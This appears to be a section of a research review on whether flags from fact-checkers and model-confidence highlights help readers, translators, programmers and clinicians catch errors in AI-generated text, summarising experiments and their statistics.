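Some kinds of error are more likely to be missed than others, such as small shifts in a number or in the strength of a recommendation. All five wrong claims that the physician found among the accepted cardiology claims were of this kind rather than outright inventions. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another claim turned a recommendation of moderate strength into one of the highest class. The checker did catch many similar errors, since two-thirds of the 59 confirmed errors it flagged involved a shifted number or a change in the strength or logic of a recommendation. Five claims are too few to show how often it misses such errors, but Masimov and colleagues calculate that a simple comparison of numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five. In the bridge paragraph, the same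 comparison would catch "every two years" where the schedule has three.

The participants in Nahar's experiments also found subtle errors hardest to detect. If checkers and readers miss the same errors, reading the unflagged sentences carefully may uncover few of them.

#### Claims the model repeats consistently

Confidence cues can miss errors that a model makes consistently, which source checks can catch. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on model to estimate, from a language model's internal activity, how uncertain each short piece of its text is. To make the training labels, they had the language model answer every prompt another 20 times. The label for a claim was the share of answers that contradicted it, among those that addressed it. If the model repeats an invented date in all 20 answers, none of them contradicts it, so the date is labeled as having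 zero uncertainty.

The cue was still useful. People who checked the output of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged 18.6% of the pieces to be wrong. Removing the most uncertain fifth lowered that to 10.5%. If that fifth were highlighted for a reader, then in every 100 pieces, about 10 of the 20 highlighted would be wrong, and about eight errors would remain among the other 80. The highlighting would have a precision of 51% and a sensitivity of 55%, without consulting any source.

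A checker that has the right document can catch an invented claim no matter how often the model repeats it. It can lose that advantage if it relies on its own memory instead, particularly when it is the same model that wrote the answer, or one trained on similar text. Masimov and colleagues raise this concern about their second checker, which had also written the answers.

#### Omissions

Checkers are much worse at noticing missing facts than wrong ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the scribe census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) changed one fact in each of a set of clinical notes. They tested whether a language model that compared the note with the transcript scored the changed note below the original. When they added or altered a fact, eight versions of the checker did so in 79% to 94% of pairs. When they removed a fact, the checkers did so in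 50% to 63% of pairs (chance is 50%).

Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several runs didn't make the checkers usable for finding omissions. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and gave false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. At that rate, about 62% of the first version's flags would be right, and about 52% of the second's. These are rough estimates, because the cut-offs set on the test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

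The method also depends on having a transcript, which limits the facts the note could be expected to contain. Nobody can list in advance everything that a research report on a broad question should mention. Yet omissions can be a large share of a text's errors. They made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the scribe census and 54% to 86% in the earlier audits of AI-written notes that it cites.

#### Inferences and degrees of support

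Some claims are inferred from a source rather than stated in it. Suppose the county's page lists a ban on vehicles over ten tonnes on the Harrow Bridge, and the chatbot writes that fire engines must take another route. The page doesn't mention fire engines, but most of them weigh more than ten tonnes, so the inference is reasonable. A checker that requires explicit support will flag the claim, while one that accepts plausible inferences will pass it but may also pass "the bridge is in poor condition", which the ban suggests but doesn't establish.

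The choice between these standards can change the number of flags more than improving the checker would. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Vachhani and colleagues on AI-written progress notes. When clinically reasonable inferences were counted as supported, the flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

The scribe census shows which errors a strict standard lets through. Its panel upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors about doses and measured values, which a model can check by comparing the note with the transcript. It upheld only 4.5% of those in which the note stated a plan or possibility as fact, such as recording a heart tracing as done when the clinic had yet to arrange it. Some of these proposals were surely mistaken, but the panel was also told to reject an error whenever it could defend doing so. Whether "we'll get a tracing" supports "tracing performed" seems an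 easy question, but in many real cases the doctor's words allow both readings, which gives the panel grounds to reject the error.

If an interface had a separate category for extrapolation, like the benchmark that Sarkar and colleagues cite, it could mark the fire-engine sentence as an inference and let the reader judge it. With only two labels, it would have to either flag the sentence as unsupported or leave it unflagged, as if the county had written it.

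## Do readers given flags judge generated text more accurately?

In three randomised experiments, researchers showed some non-specialist readers AI-written text with marks, showed others the same text without them, and scored both groups' answers. The results were mixed. Colouring doubtful figures more than doubled accuracy on a shopping question that the AI tended to get wrong. On medical questions, marks did not improve accuracy. On logic questions, highlighting made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice, and possibly its right advice too.

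All three experiments used confidence cues rather than flags from a checker. They are still the best evidence on how people respond when part of an answer is marked and their judgments can be scored against a correct answer.

### Marks that fell on the error

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose between two SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The right choice was the vehicle with more cargo space for its length. The published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), gives the same accuracy figures.

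In a first experiment without marks, 90 people used either a search engine or an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both groups got more than 90% of the four easy comparisons right. In the fifth, the assistant tended to give a 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the car seem less roomy than it was. On that comparison, search-engine users chose correctly 93% of the time and assistant users 47%. Nobody who received a wrong figure went back to question it, and the two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

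The second experiment added the marks. Its 120 participants used an assistant built on the older GPT-3, because the researchers could not get word probabilities from GPT-3.5. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw only the red highlights. Each person made two easy comparisons and then one with the 4Runner.

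On the 4Runner comparison, 26% of people given plain answers chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green marks and 53% of those who saw only red marks. On the easy comparisons, accuracy was high in all three groups, so there is no sign that the marks put people off correct answers. But the generated answers to the easy comparisons were mostly right and mostly high-confidence, so people saw few false alarms.

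The improvement came largely from people asking follow-up questions. In the plain group, 19 people began both the second and the third comparison with a question that covered both vehicles and both measurements. All 19 got the second comparison right and the third wrong, and only two asked a useful follow-up question on either. In the marked groups, 24 people began the second comparison this way, and five of them followed up. On the third, 31 people began this way, and 15 followed up. The marks therefore prompted many more people to check, though about half of those 31 still didn't.

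The study's design made these marks unusually useful. To control when the assistant erred, Spatharioti and colleagues put the correct measurements into its instructions for every query except the first one of the third comparison. GPT-3 mostly repeated the measurements with high probability when it had them, but without them it often produced a wrong figure with low probability, so the red marks tended to fall on the error. Anyone who asked again then got an answer from a model that had the correct measurements, whereas an ordinary chatbot may repeat the same error.

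Participants chose between only two vehicles, so guessing would have been right half the time. The plain group scored far below that because the wrong figure favored the wrong vehicle. The marks kept many people from being misled, but more than 40% of those who saw them still chose wrongly. Follow-up questions took some extra time, so part of the gain may have come from people working longer rather than directing their effort better.

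### Marks on difficult medical answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, set a harder task. They selected for people with a degree and no medical job, recruiting 275 in the United States. They excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks and analysed the remaining 192, in four groups of 48. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using a prepared answer to each from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

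One group saw no cue. The other three saw the same answers with different displays:

- Word-level cues shaded each word in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. Readers could hover over a word for the exact value and set a threshold for the shading.
- Step-level cues appeared in a diagram that linked the answer's main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty percentage.
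- The whole-answer cue was a bar showing one percentage for the entire answer.

The table combines the overall figures from the paper's text with the separate figures for right and wrong answers from its table of results.

| Cue | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 52.8% |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 88.1% | 41.7% |
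| Steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 81.6% | 49.4% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 76.8% | 43.7% |

None of the cues significantly changed overall accuracy, but word-level cues significantly raised agreement with the AI. People who saw them accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues give "local reassurance". If red shading on a few words makes the rest look sound, it could raise trust in an answer whose main claim is false.

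The size of the harm on wrong answers is uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. For the group without cues, agreement with wrong answers is 47.2% in the results table but 51.7% in the text. Disagreeing with a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is correct, so accuracy on wrong answers was either 52.8% or 48.3%. The lower figure fits the overall accuracy of 65.7% better. If the text's figures are correct for both groups, word-level cues lowered accuracy on wrong answers by about six points instead of 11. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between the cues' effects on agreement with right and wrong answers.

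Step-level cues led people to check less, but their accuracy barely changed. People opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The link figures are inconsistent, however. Later in the text, the rates for the step-level group are 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to 31.8% because both are lower. Both sets of figures show people checking more often when the AI was wrong.

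The researchers think people may have used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. Per-claim flags could have the same effect, perhaps more strongly, because a flag implies that software has already checked the sources. A reader might then open fewer sources and skip one that would reveal an error the software missed.

This experiment does not establish that finer marks are worse than coarse ones, because the groups differed in more than the level of detail. The word-level values came from the probabilities the model gave its words, while the researchers obtained the other values by asking the model how uncertain it was. The display also differed: one group saw shading, another a diagram and another a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice, and that forcing one design on all of them would have been artificial. That is a fair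 reason, but any difference between the groups could be due to the level of detail, the source of the values or the display.

### Following less advice of both kinds

In the SUV and medical experiments, participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the results don't show what they would have said without it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people answer each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's advice. Of the 400 US participants, about 100 received plain advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 100 received the same advice with uncertain words highlighted. The researchers used the remaining two groups to test other ways of discouraging overreliance.

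Every participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Good and bad advice appeared equally often. The software coloured words strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. Every page included a reminder that red meant "uncertain" and pink meant "slightly uncertain".

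On the LSAT logic questions, Bo and colleagues looked at cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. People rejected wrong advice 44% of the time when it was plain and 62% when it had highlights, a statistically significant difference (p = .01). They followed correct advice 66% of the time when it was plain and 52% when it had highlights. That difference is not significant (p = .1), so the results suggest, but don't establish, that highlighting makes people reject correct advice.

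The jar estimates give somewhat firmer evidence that highlighting makes people less likely to follow helpful advice, but only under one definition of following. If following means adopting the AI's number almost exactly, highlighting cut the share of people who followed helpful advice from 47% to 30% (p = .02). If it means moving at all, or at least halfway, towards the AI's number, there was no significant drop. The p-value of .02 is modest evidence, because the paper's main results include 36 comparisons between a treatment and plain advice, and one or two of those would come out significant by chance even if no treatment had any effect.

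Accuracy did not differ significantly between the highlighted and plain groups in either task. On the LSAT, participants across all groups were right 36.0% of the time at first and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had taken the AI's answer whenever only the AI was right and kept their own whenever only they were right.

Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If the LSAT percentages are accurate, highlighting leads people to follow 18 fewer of every 100 pieces of wrong advice and 14 fewer of every 100 pieces of right advice. These effects cancel out when about 56% of the advice that contradicts people's first answers is right. In the experiment, half of all the advice was right. If 90% of the contradicting advice were right, highlighting would lower the share of good decisions from about 64% to 53%. This calculation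 assumes that people respond to the colours the same way when the AI is more reliable, and the drop in right advice followed might be due to chance.

On the LSAT questions, a general disclaimer that marked no specific text did better than highlighting. It was the only treatment that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice there, with people following 71% of right advice and declining 56% of wrong advice. Highlighting also slowed people down, and those who saw it gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. That would be a serious fault in a flag, since readers who have become more confident in a wrong answer have little reason to check it.

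### Marks backed by a check of the data

Another experiment more closely resembled real claim checking. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built software that checks written statements about website visits, such as the share of shoppers who abandoned their carts, against the underlying data. Readers can hover over a claim to see the calculation behind it. In a test, 90 people recruited online reviewed claims, some with deliberate errors. They saw the claims with these calculations, with computer code or with no explanation.

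People rated the wrong claims as less accurate when they could see the linked calculations than when they saw code or no explanation. In a companion experiment with another 90 people, in which every claim was correct, people rated the claims as more accurate with linked calculations than with no explanation. Linked calculations therefore moved ratings in the right direction for both wrong and correct claims, which marks did not do in either the medical or the logic experiment.

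However, these are ratings, and as in Nahar's experiments, people can rate a claim lower without rejecting it. Law and colleagues gave people the evidence along with the result of the check, so the experiment can't show how a flag alone would have affected ratings. The marks came from the data rather than the model's confidence, so readers could see why a claim was wrong, which is still encouraging for flags.

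### Why the results differ

#### Where the marks fell

The SUV experiment's marks tended to land on the error, which is its clearest difference from the other two experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce what current systems might show, so they used the model's uncertainty as they found it rather than selecting answers for which it was accurate. Models are often confident when wrong. The researchers also balanced the eight questions for how uncertain the answers looked. If right answers looked uncertain as often as wrong ones, the cues could not have helped anyone tell them apart. Some participants commented that the AI's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers.

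Word probabilities can also mislead readers when a word has synonyms. In the sentence about the Harrow Bridge, a model might give "closed" a low probability only because "shut" would have worked as well, and the colour would then mark a harmless choice of verb. This problem is smaller in the study by Spatharioti and colleagues, which marked only measurements, such as the length of a car, that have few synonyms. Bo and colleagues highlighted words throughout an argument, where a low probability often has nothing to do with whether the argument is sound.

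The medical and logic experiments measured how people responded to the cues, but not how often the cues marked actual errors. Their weak results could mean that people ignored accurate cues, or that the cues were inaccurate and following them didn't help. A checker with access to the right source should mark errors more accurately.

#### Whether readers could check

A mark can help more if the reader has a way to resolve the doubt it raises. In the SUV experiment, one more question to the assistant usually resolved it. Participants in the medical experiment had links and a search panel, but the researchers had chosen questions that most laypeople and popular search engines can't readily answer. Some of the links in the AI's answers were also broken. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right, the score expected from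 guessing.

Bo and colleagues deliberately chose the LSAT questions and the jars as tasks that people couldn't solve by looking something up. When a word was highlighted, people could only think again or trust the advice less, so a general loss of trust is unsurprising.

Per-claim flags vary in how much they help readers check a claim. If a flag on a claim that inspections happen "every two years" links to the county's inspection schedule, the reader can check it quickly. A "no support found" flag on a claim about a 1987 closure leaves the reader to search for a source that may not exist, and many will just delete the sentence or leave it alone.

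#### How the tasks turned doubt into a score

The number of possible answers also affects how much accuracy a mark can add. Readers who reject a wrong answer must be right when there are only two options, as with two vehicles or a yes-or-no question, but on LSAT questions, which have five options, they may still choose another wrong answer. This may partly explain why highlighting increased the rejection of wrong LSAT advice by 18 points without a significant gain in accuracy.

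Readers of a report mostly face a third kind of task, which is to recognise that a claim is unsupported. This is useful in itself, because they can avoid relying on a wrong inspection interval without knowing the right one. A score based only on correct final answers could therefore underrate flags for some purposes. It could also overrate them, for example in a two-option test where people doubt every marked claim without understanding what is wrong with it.

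#### How much the samples can show

The largest effect comes from a small experiment. If Spatharioti and colleagues divided their participants equally, each group had about 40 people, and the improvement from red and green marks could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percentage points. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on one recurring error about one car, the 4Runner. Repeating the experiment with thousands of people and the same error would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the marks work on other errors.

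In the medical experiment, each group gave 384 answers, 192 of them on questions the AI got wrong. If the answers were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about seven percentage points overall and ten on the questions the AI got wrong. The true margins are probably wider, because answers from the same person, or to the same question, tend to be alike. A gain as large as the one in the SUV task is therefore very unlikely for these cues and questions, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Bo and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, but everyone answered only the same two LSAT questions.

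### From single answers to reports

In all three experiments, people knew from the question which part of the AI's answer mattered. Someone choosing a delivery vehicle knows that cargo space is important and has to use the figure. Readers of a long report, however, have to notice a doubtful claim while reading for some other purpose, and they don't have to act on it. Flags might help these readers more, because they could show them where to look, as the question did in the experiments. They might also help less, because a reader with no decision to make can scroll past them.

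The AI was also wrong far more often than a usable report would be. It erred on half of the medical questions, gave bad advice half the time in Bo's experiment, and made an error in one of the three comparisons in the SUV experiment. Two related tests also used AI answers that were wrong half the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations, sources and inconsistencies, and *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting supporting facts helped students check answers faster. In a report with few errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

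The SUV, medical and logic experiments all used short answers and scored one decision per question, so we can't tell from them how many unsupported claims a reader would find among 200. A larger sample alone won't fill this gap. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 people right and wrong chatbot answers with indicators of confidence or sources, but measured what people thought of the answers, not whether they found the errors. Research on longer text has begun, for example with *U-Lens* (2026), which addresses uncertainty in long AI answers.

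They also didn't test whether marks change u, the share of unmarked errors that readers still find. As a rough illustration, suppose the SUV results carried over to a report, so that readers found 26% of errors unaided and acted on 55% of marked ones. If readers still found 26% of the unmarked errors, a checker that flags 80% of errors would raise detection to 49%, and one with the 39% sensitivity estimated for the cardiology checker would raise it to 37%. If the flags made readers less watchful, so that they found only 10% of the unmarked errors, detection with the weaker checker would be 28%, two points better than with no flags.

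## Do flags help people who check text for a living?

Translators, programmers and clinicians correct machine-written drafts as part of their work. Marks on a draft affect how they edit it, but it is less clear whether the finished text has fewer errors. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected more of the errors that the researchers had planted when the drafts had highlights. But automatic highlights did not reduce the number of serious errors left in a sample of the finished translations.

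People who check text for a living work under better conditions than ordinary readers. Someone reading a report can doubt a sentence and move on, but a translator has to hand over a corrected text and must decide whether to change it. Professionals also know the subject and usually have the source beside them. (Lawyers checking the cases cited in an AI-written brief may have to look them up first.)

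These conditions should raise both a, the share of correctly flagged errors that people act on, and b, the share of errors people find without flags. A higher b leaves less for flags to add. But b can be low even under these conditions. Without highlights, the translators corrected only 44% of the planted errors. In a small trial reported in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians working without flags changed 47% of the unsupported sentences in AI-written medical summaries.

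### Where translators made their changes

Of the 42 professionals who took part in the translation study, 24 corrected the same English texts in machine translation, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words in all. Each translator worked with one of four displays, so each display had three translators per language:

- No highlights.
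- Confidence cues. The software translated with parts of the model's network randomly switched off, repeated this ten times, and highlighted words whose probability varied most.
- Highlights from a checker, XCOMET-XXL, trained on errors that people had marked in other translations. These come closest to per-claim flags, because the checker compares the draft with its source.
- Highlights from human edits. Three other translators per language had already corrected the drafts, and the software highlighted words that at least two of them had changed.

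The table shows the share of characters that translators changed, calculated from the rates and ratios that Sarti and colleagues published. The "hidden" columns show how much the translators without highlights changed in the same passages.

| Language and highlights | Marked text, highlights shown | Marked text, highlights hidden | Unmarked text, highlights shown | Unmarked text, highlights hidden |
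|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, confidence cues | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, checker | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, human edits | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, confidence cues | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, checker | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, human edits | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |

The Italian translators who saw highlights changed about twice as much of the marked text as those who didn't, and far more of the unmarked text. The Dutch translators who saw highlights changed about as much of the marked text as those who didn't, but much less of the unmarked text. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. With three people per display, the difference could also be due to chance. For example, the Dutch translators without highlights may have been heavy editors.

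No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of those who had highlights worked more slowly on the medical abstracts than on a later set without highlights, some taking twice as long. The same proportion worked faster on the social media posts, by up to three times. This comparison is rough because the later set was short, with only two medical abstracts. Sarti and colleagues think that highlights in the abstracts led translators to check terminology, while those in the posts often marked style issues that were quick to fix. They also report that highlights significantly sped up the Italian translators, but the coefficients for Italian with highlights in their table of editing times suggest longer times.

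### Errors corrected and errors left

To test whether more editing removes errors, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as a missing "no", swapped numbers and a wrong acronym. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights, 60% with confidence cues, 60% with the checker's highlights and 63% with highlights from human edits.

The confidence cues marked every planted error in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. The checker and the human edits each marked just under two-thirds of the errors, and translators who saw those highlights corrected about as many. So even professionals with the source beside them often left highlighted errors uncorrected.

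The checker left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights corrected those three 36% of the time, and translators without highlights corrected them 39% of the time. This difference doesn't suggest that highlights made translators less vigilant, but the comparison is based on only 18 chances to correct an error in each group.

The results were less favourable for errors that the translation model had made itself. Other professional translators marked the errors remaining in a random sample of 148 segments, most about a sentence long. The table gives the average number of these errors per translator.

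| Version | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft before editing | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Edited with confidence cues | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
| Edited with checker's highlights | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Edited with highlights from human edits | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |

Across the two languages, translators without highlights left 43 major errors in total, compared with 60 for those with confidence cues and 58 for those with the checker's highlights. The Italian translators without highlights changed only 5% of the characters, less than any other group, but left fewer major errors than either Italian group with automatic highlights.

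The results do not show that automatic highlights add errors. The researchers balanced the groups for speed but not for thoroughness, and one careless translator in a group of three can shift its average a long way. The planted errors were also unusually clear, while the annotators' counts include faults of style and readability, on which competent translators may disagree. Highlights may help professionals catch blatant errors, but these results give no evidence that automatic ones improve the finished translation as a whole.

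The translators mostly said the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results suggest they were wrong, at least for the planted errors.

### Marked and unmarked errors in dictated text

Speech recognition researchers had tried similar marks much earlier. Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, highlighted suspect words in dictated text and added a command that moved the cursor to the next one. Simple experiments suggested that this could be useful.

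In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson counted marked and unmarked errors separately. Their participants were 16 volunteers from a university campus, not professional transcribers. Each read short paragraphs aloud, then saw the software's transcript with the original hidden. In half of the trials, the software underlined doubtful words, using a stronger red for more doubtful ones. Participants clicked on every error they could find, and the software corrected it at once, so the experiment measured detection without typing time.

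Participants found 84% of errors with underlining and 81% without, which was not a significant difference. They found 92% of the errors that the software underlined, compared with 81% of the same kind of error when underlining was off (p = .001). They found 71% of the errors that the software failed to underline, compared with 82% without underlining, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .085). Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that people trusted the underlines and stopped checking the other words.

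In the formula that compares detection with and without flags, these results give a = 0.92, u = 0.71 and b = 0.81. Total detection was 84%, which implies that the software underlined about 62% of the errors. The break-even sensitivity is (0.81 − 0.71)/(0.92 − 0.71), or about 48%. The software was modestly above that level, so the underlining raised detection modestly, from 81% to 84%. If people had found unmarked errors as often as they did without flags, the total would have been about 88%.

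The published error rates imply that roughly four in ten underlined words were actual errors. Still, people did not click on everything underlined in red, and they made slightly fewer mistaken clicks with the underlining than without it. Checking took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with underlining and 9.0 without, again not a significant difference.

Dictation also made errors easier to find than they would be in a report. The participants had just read the correct words aloud, and about one word in 12 was wrong, so they had good reason to keep looking. According to *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025), early evidence on such marks showed either unreliable scores or limited benefits. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tested people who listened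 to the text instead of reading it. Listeners detected 12% more errors, in relative terms, when the software slowed the audio only where the recogniser's confidence was low than when it slowed all of the audio.

### How much a better checker would add

The highlights from human edits in the translation study were meant to show what a much better checker could achieve, and they were closer to the changes translators wanted. On a measure of how well marks match the places where translators agree a change is needed, where 1 is perfect, the confidence cues scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch. The checker scored 0.16 and 0.19, and a single human translator scored 0.53 and 0.55.

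The effect on the finished text differed by language. Italian translators left six major errors with these highlights and 19 without them. Dutch translators left 32 with them and 24 without. A more accurate checker might therefore remove most of the remaining major errors or none of them, and three translators per group are too few to tell which. These highlights also missed over a third of the planted errors in at least one language and presumably marked some changes that were only a matter of taste.

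A study of programmers showed more clearly which words to mark. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 employees of a large technology company to complete three short Python programming tasks. For each task, they had ten minutes to correct flawed code from Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Each participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them) that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit.

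The researchers predicted the edits by having other programmers correct the same code beforehand. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six programmers who had worked on that task had changed it. They set the cut-off for the probability highlights so that both methods marked about the same amount of code.

| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
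| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the probability highlights. They were also faster than without highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = .066). With the likely-edit highlights, they typed significantly less new code than without highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of highlight made the code more correct. The effect on correctness is hard to judge because programmers ran out of time on 70% of tasks without highlights and 44% with the likely-edit highlights.

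The probability highlights often marked harmless choices, such as the name of a new variable. Programmers changed 26% of these tokens, barely more than the 23% they changed when the same tokens had no highlight. They changed 65% of the tokens marked by the likely-edit method, compared with 47% when the same tokens had no highlight. Highlights therefore made people more likely to edit code that looked worth changing.

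There is also no sign that the highlights discouraged people from editing unmarked code. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that 87% of the tokens left unmarked by the likely-edit method stayed unchanged, compared with 79% of all tokens in the code without highlights. But the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the method would have marked, and removing those by a rough calculation raises that figure to about 87% as well.

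Programmers can act on a correct highlight and still leave a fault in the code. In one task, deleting a highlighted zero was enough to pass every test, but the code still failed on an input that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who had the likely-edit highlights submitted code with this fault, as did two of the 11 without highlights. Those three submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average instead of 7.5. The highlight may have made them think they had finished, but with so few people this is only a hint.

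In both studies, the best highlights came from people who had already corrected the same draft. A working product can't get such highlights for a new text, because no one has corrected it yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest predicting edits from large records of programmers' edits instead, but those predictions would probably be less accurate than the ones from their nine volunteers.

### Clinicians reviewing AI summaries

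Medical notes are a natural place for flags because clinicians are already supposed to review them. Fox and colleagues point out that AI scribes come with the reassurance that a clinician signs every note. Much of the research tests the checker alone. In *CuraView* (2026), a checker marked 45 of 154 sentences as hallucinations in discharge summaries written by Meditron-7B, an open medical model. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared a checker's judgements of replies to patients with physicians' judgements. Neither result shows what clinicians would do with the flags.

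Bedi and colleagues tested flags with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, who each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays. The clinicians had the source beside each summary and could edit the summary freely. In 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, the software flagged summary sentences that seemed unsupported and source sentences that seemed important but missing from the summary.

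The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't. The flags probably don't explain the difference, because in the reviews with flags, the clinicians changed 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. If the flags had been useful, the clinicians should have changed a larger share of the flagged sentences.

These percentages are based on small numbers. If the documents contained unsupported sentences at the same rate as the larger collections they came from, each group of reviews had only about 40 of them, so a gap of nine percentage points is about four sentences. A language model, GPT-5, also decided which sentences counted as unsupported. The trial is therefore consistent with flags having a useful effect or no effect.

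False flags may have limited the benefit. Published figures for a later version of the checker imply that about 28% of its flags on consultation summaries and about 39% of its flags on hospital summaries were correct. That version caught about 86% to 88% of the unsupported sentences in these two collections, so most of its flags were wrong mainly because such sentences were rare, at 4% to 6% of the total. The clinicians used an earlier version, whose rates may have differed.

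In the paper's most prominent result, the share of important missing facts "covered" during review rose from 50% to 79% with the software's help, and the reviews took no longer. But this measure counts a fact as covered whenever the software marked it, even if the clinician ignored the mark. Clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences the software had marked as omitted. The share of missing facts they highlighted themselves rose from 50% to 60%, which was not statistically significant (p = .08).

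In GPT-5's assessment of 70 of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without the software's marks. The information clinicians saw on screen therefore did not clearly make it into the finished summaries. Work habits may be part of the reason, since one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch and so relying less on the marks.

<!-- Note for the editor: this section covers no trials with lawyers, because the search for them could not be run. Their absence here does not mean that none exist. -->

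## What happens to unsupported statements that carry no flag?

The trial with three clinicians gave no sign that flags made anyone careless about the rest of the summary. But the trial was very small, and in some studies of spelling checkers, mammograms and news headlines, people who saw marks did worse on the unmarked errors than people who saw no marks.

This could be because readers with little time look closely at the flagged sentences and skim or skip the rest. It could also be because they read an unflagged sentence but assume that the software checked it and found nothing wrong. In the bridge paragraph, the wrong inspection interval has no flag. One reader may never get to it because the flagged sentence about the closure took up their attention. Another may read it, half remember a different number in the schedule, and accept "every two years" because the software didn't flag it.

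More time might help the first reader. The second needs to know that a missing flag can be weak evidence that a statement is supported. Flags can also make readers more careful, as the general warning did in Nahar's 2024 experiment. So u, the share of unflagged errors that readers still find, could be higher or lower with flags than without them.

### Errors that a spelling checker missed

In 2005, Dennis Galletta and his colleagues published an experiment in which 65 students corrected a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker marked, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it marked as wrong. The researchers also used admission-test scores to divide the students into stronger and weaker verbal groups.

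The checker helped both groups correct the errors it marked, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. With the checker off, the stronger students were much better than the weaker ones at correcting the errors it missed. They lost this advantage when it was on, and left nearly twice as many of those errors uncorrected as they did with it off. Both groups also wrongly changed more of the correct passages with the checker on.

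How far u fell depends on its starting value. If the stronger students left one of the five unmarked errors in place when working alone, leaving two would lower u from 80% to 60%. If they left two when working alone, leaving four would lower u from 60% to 20%.

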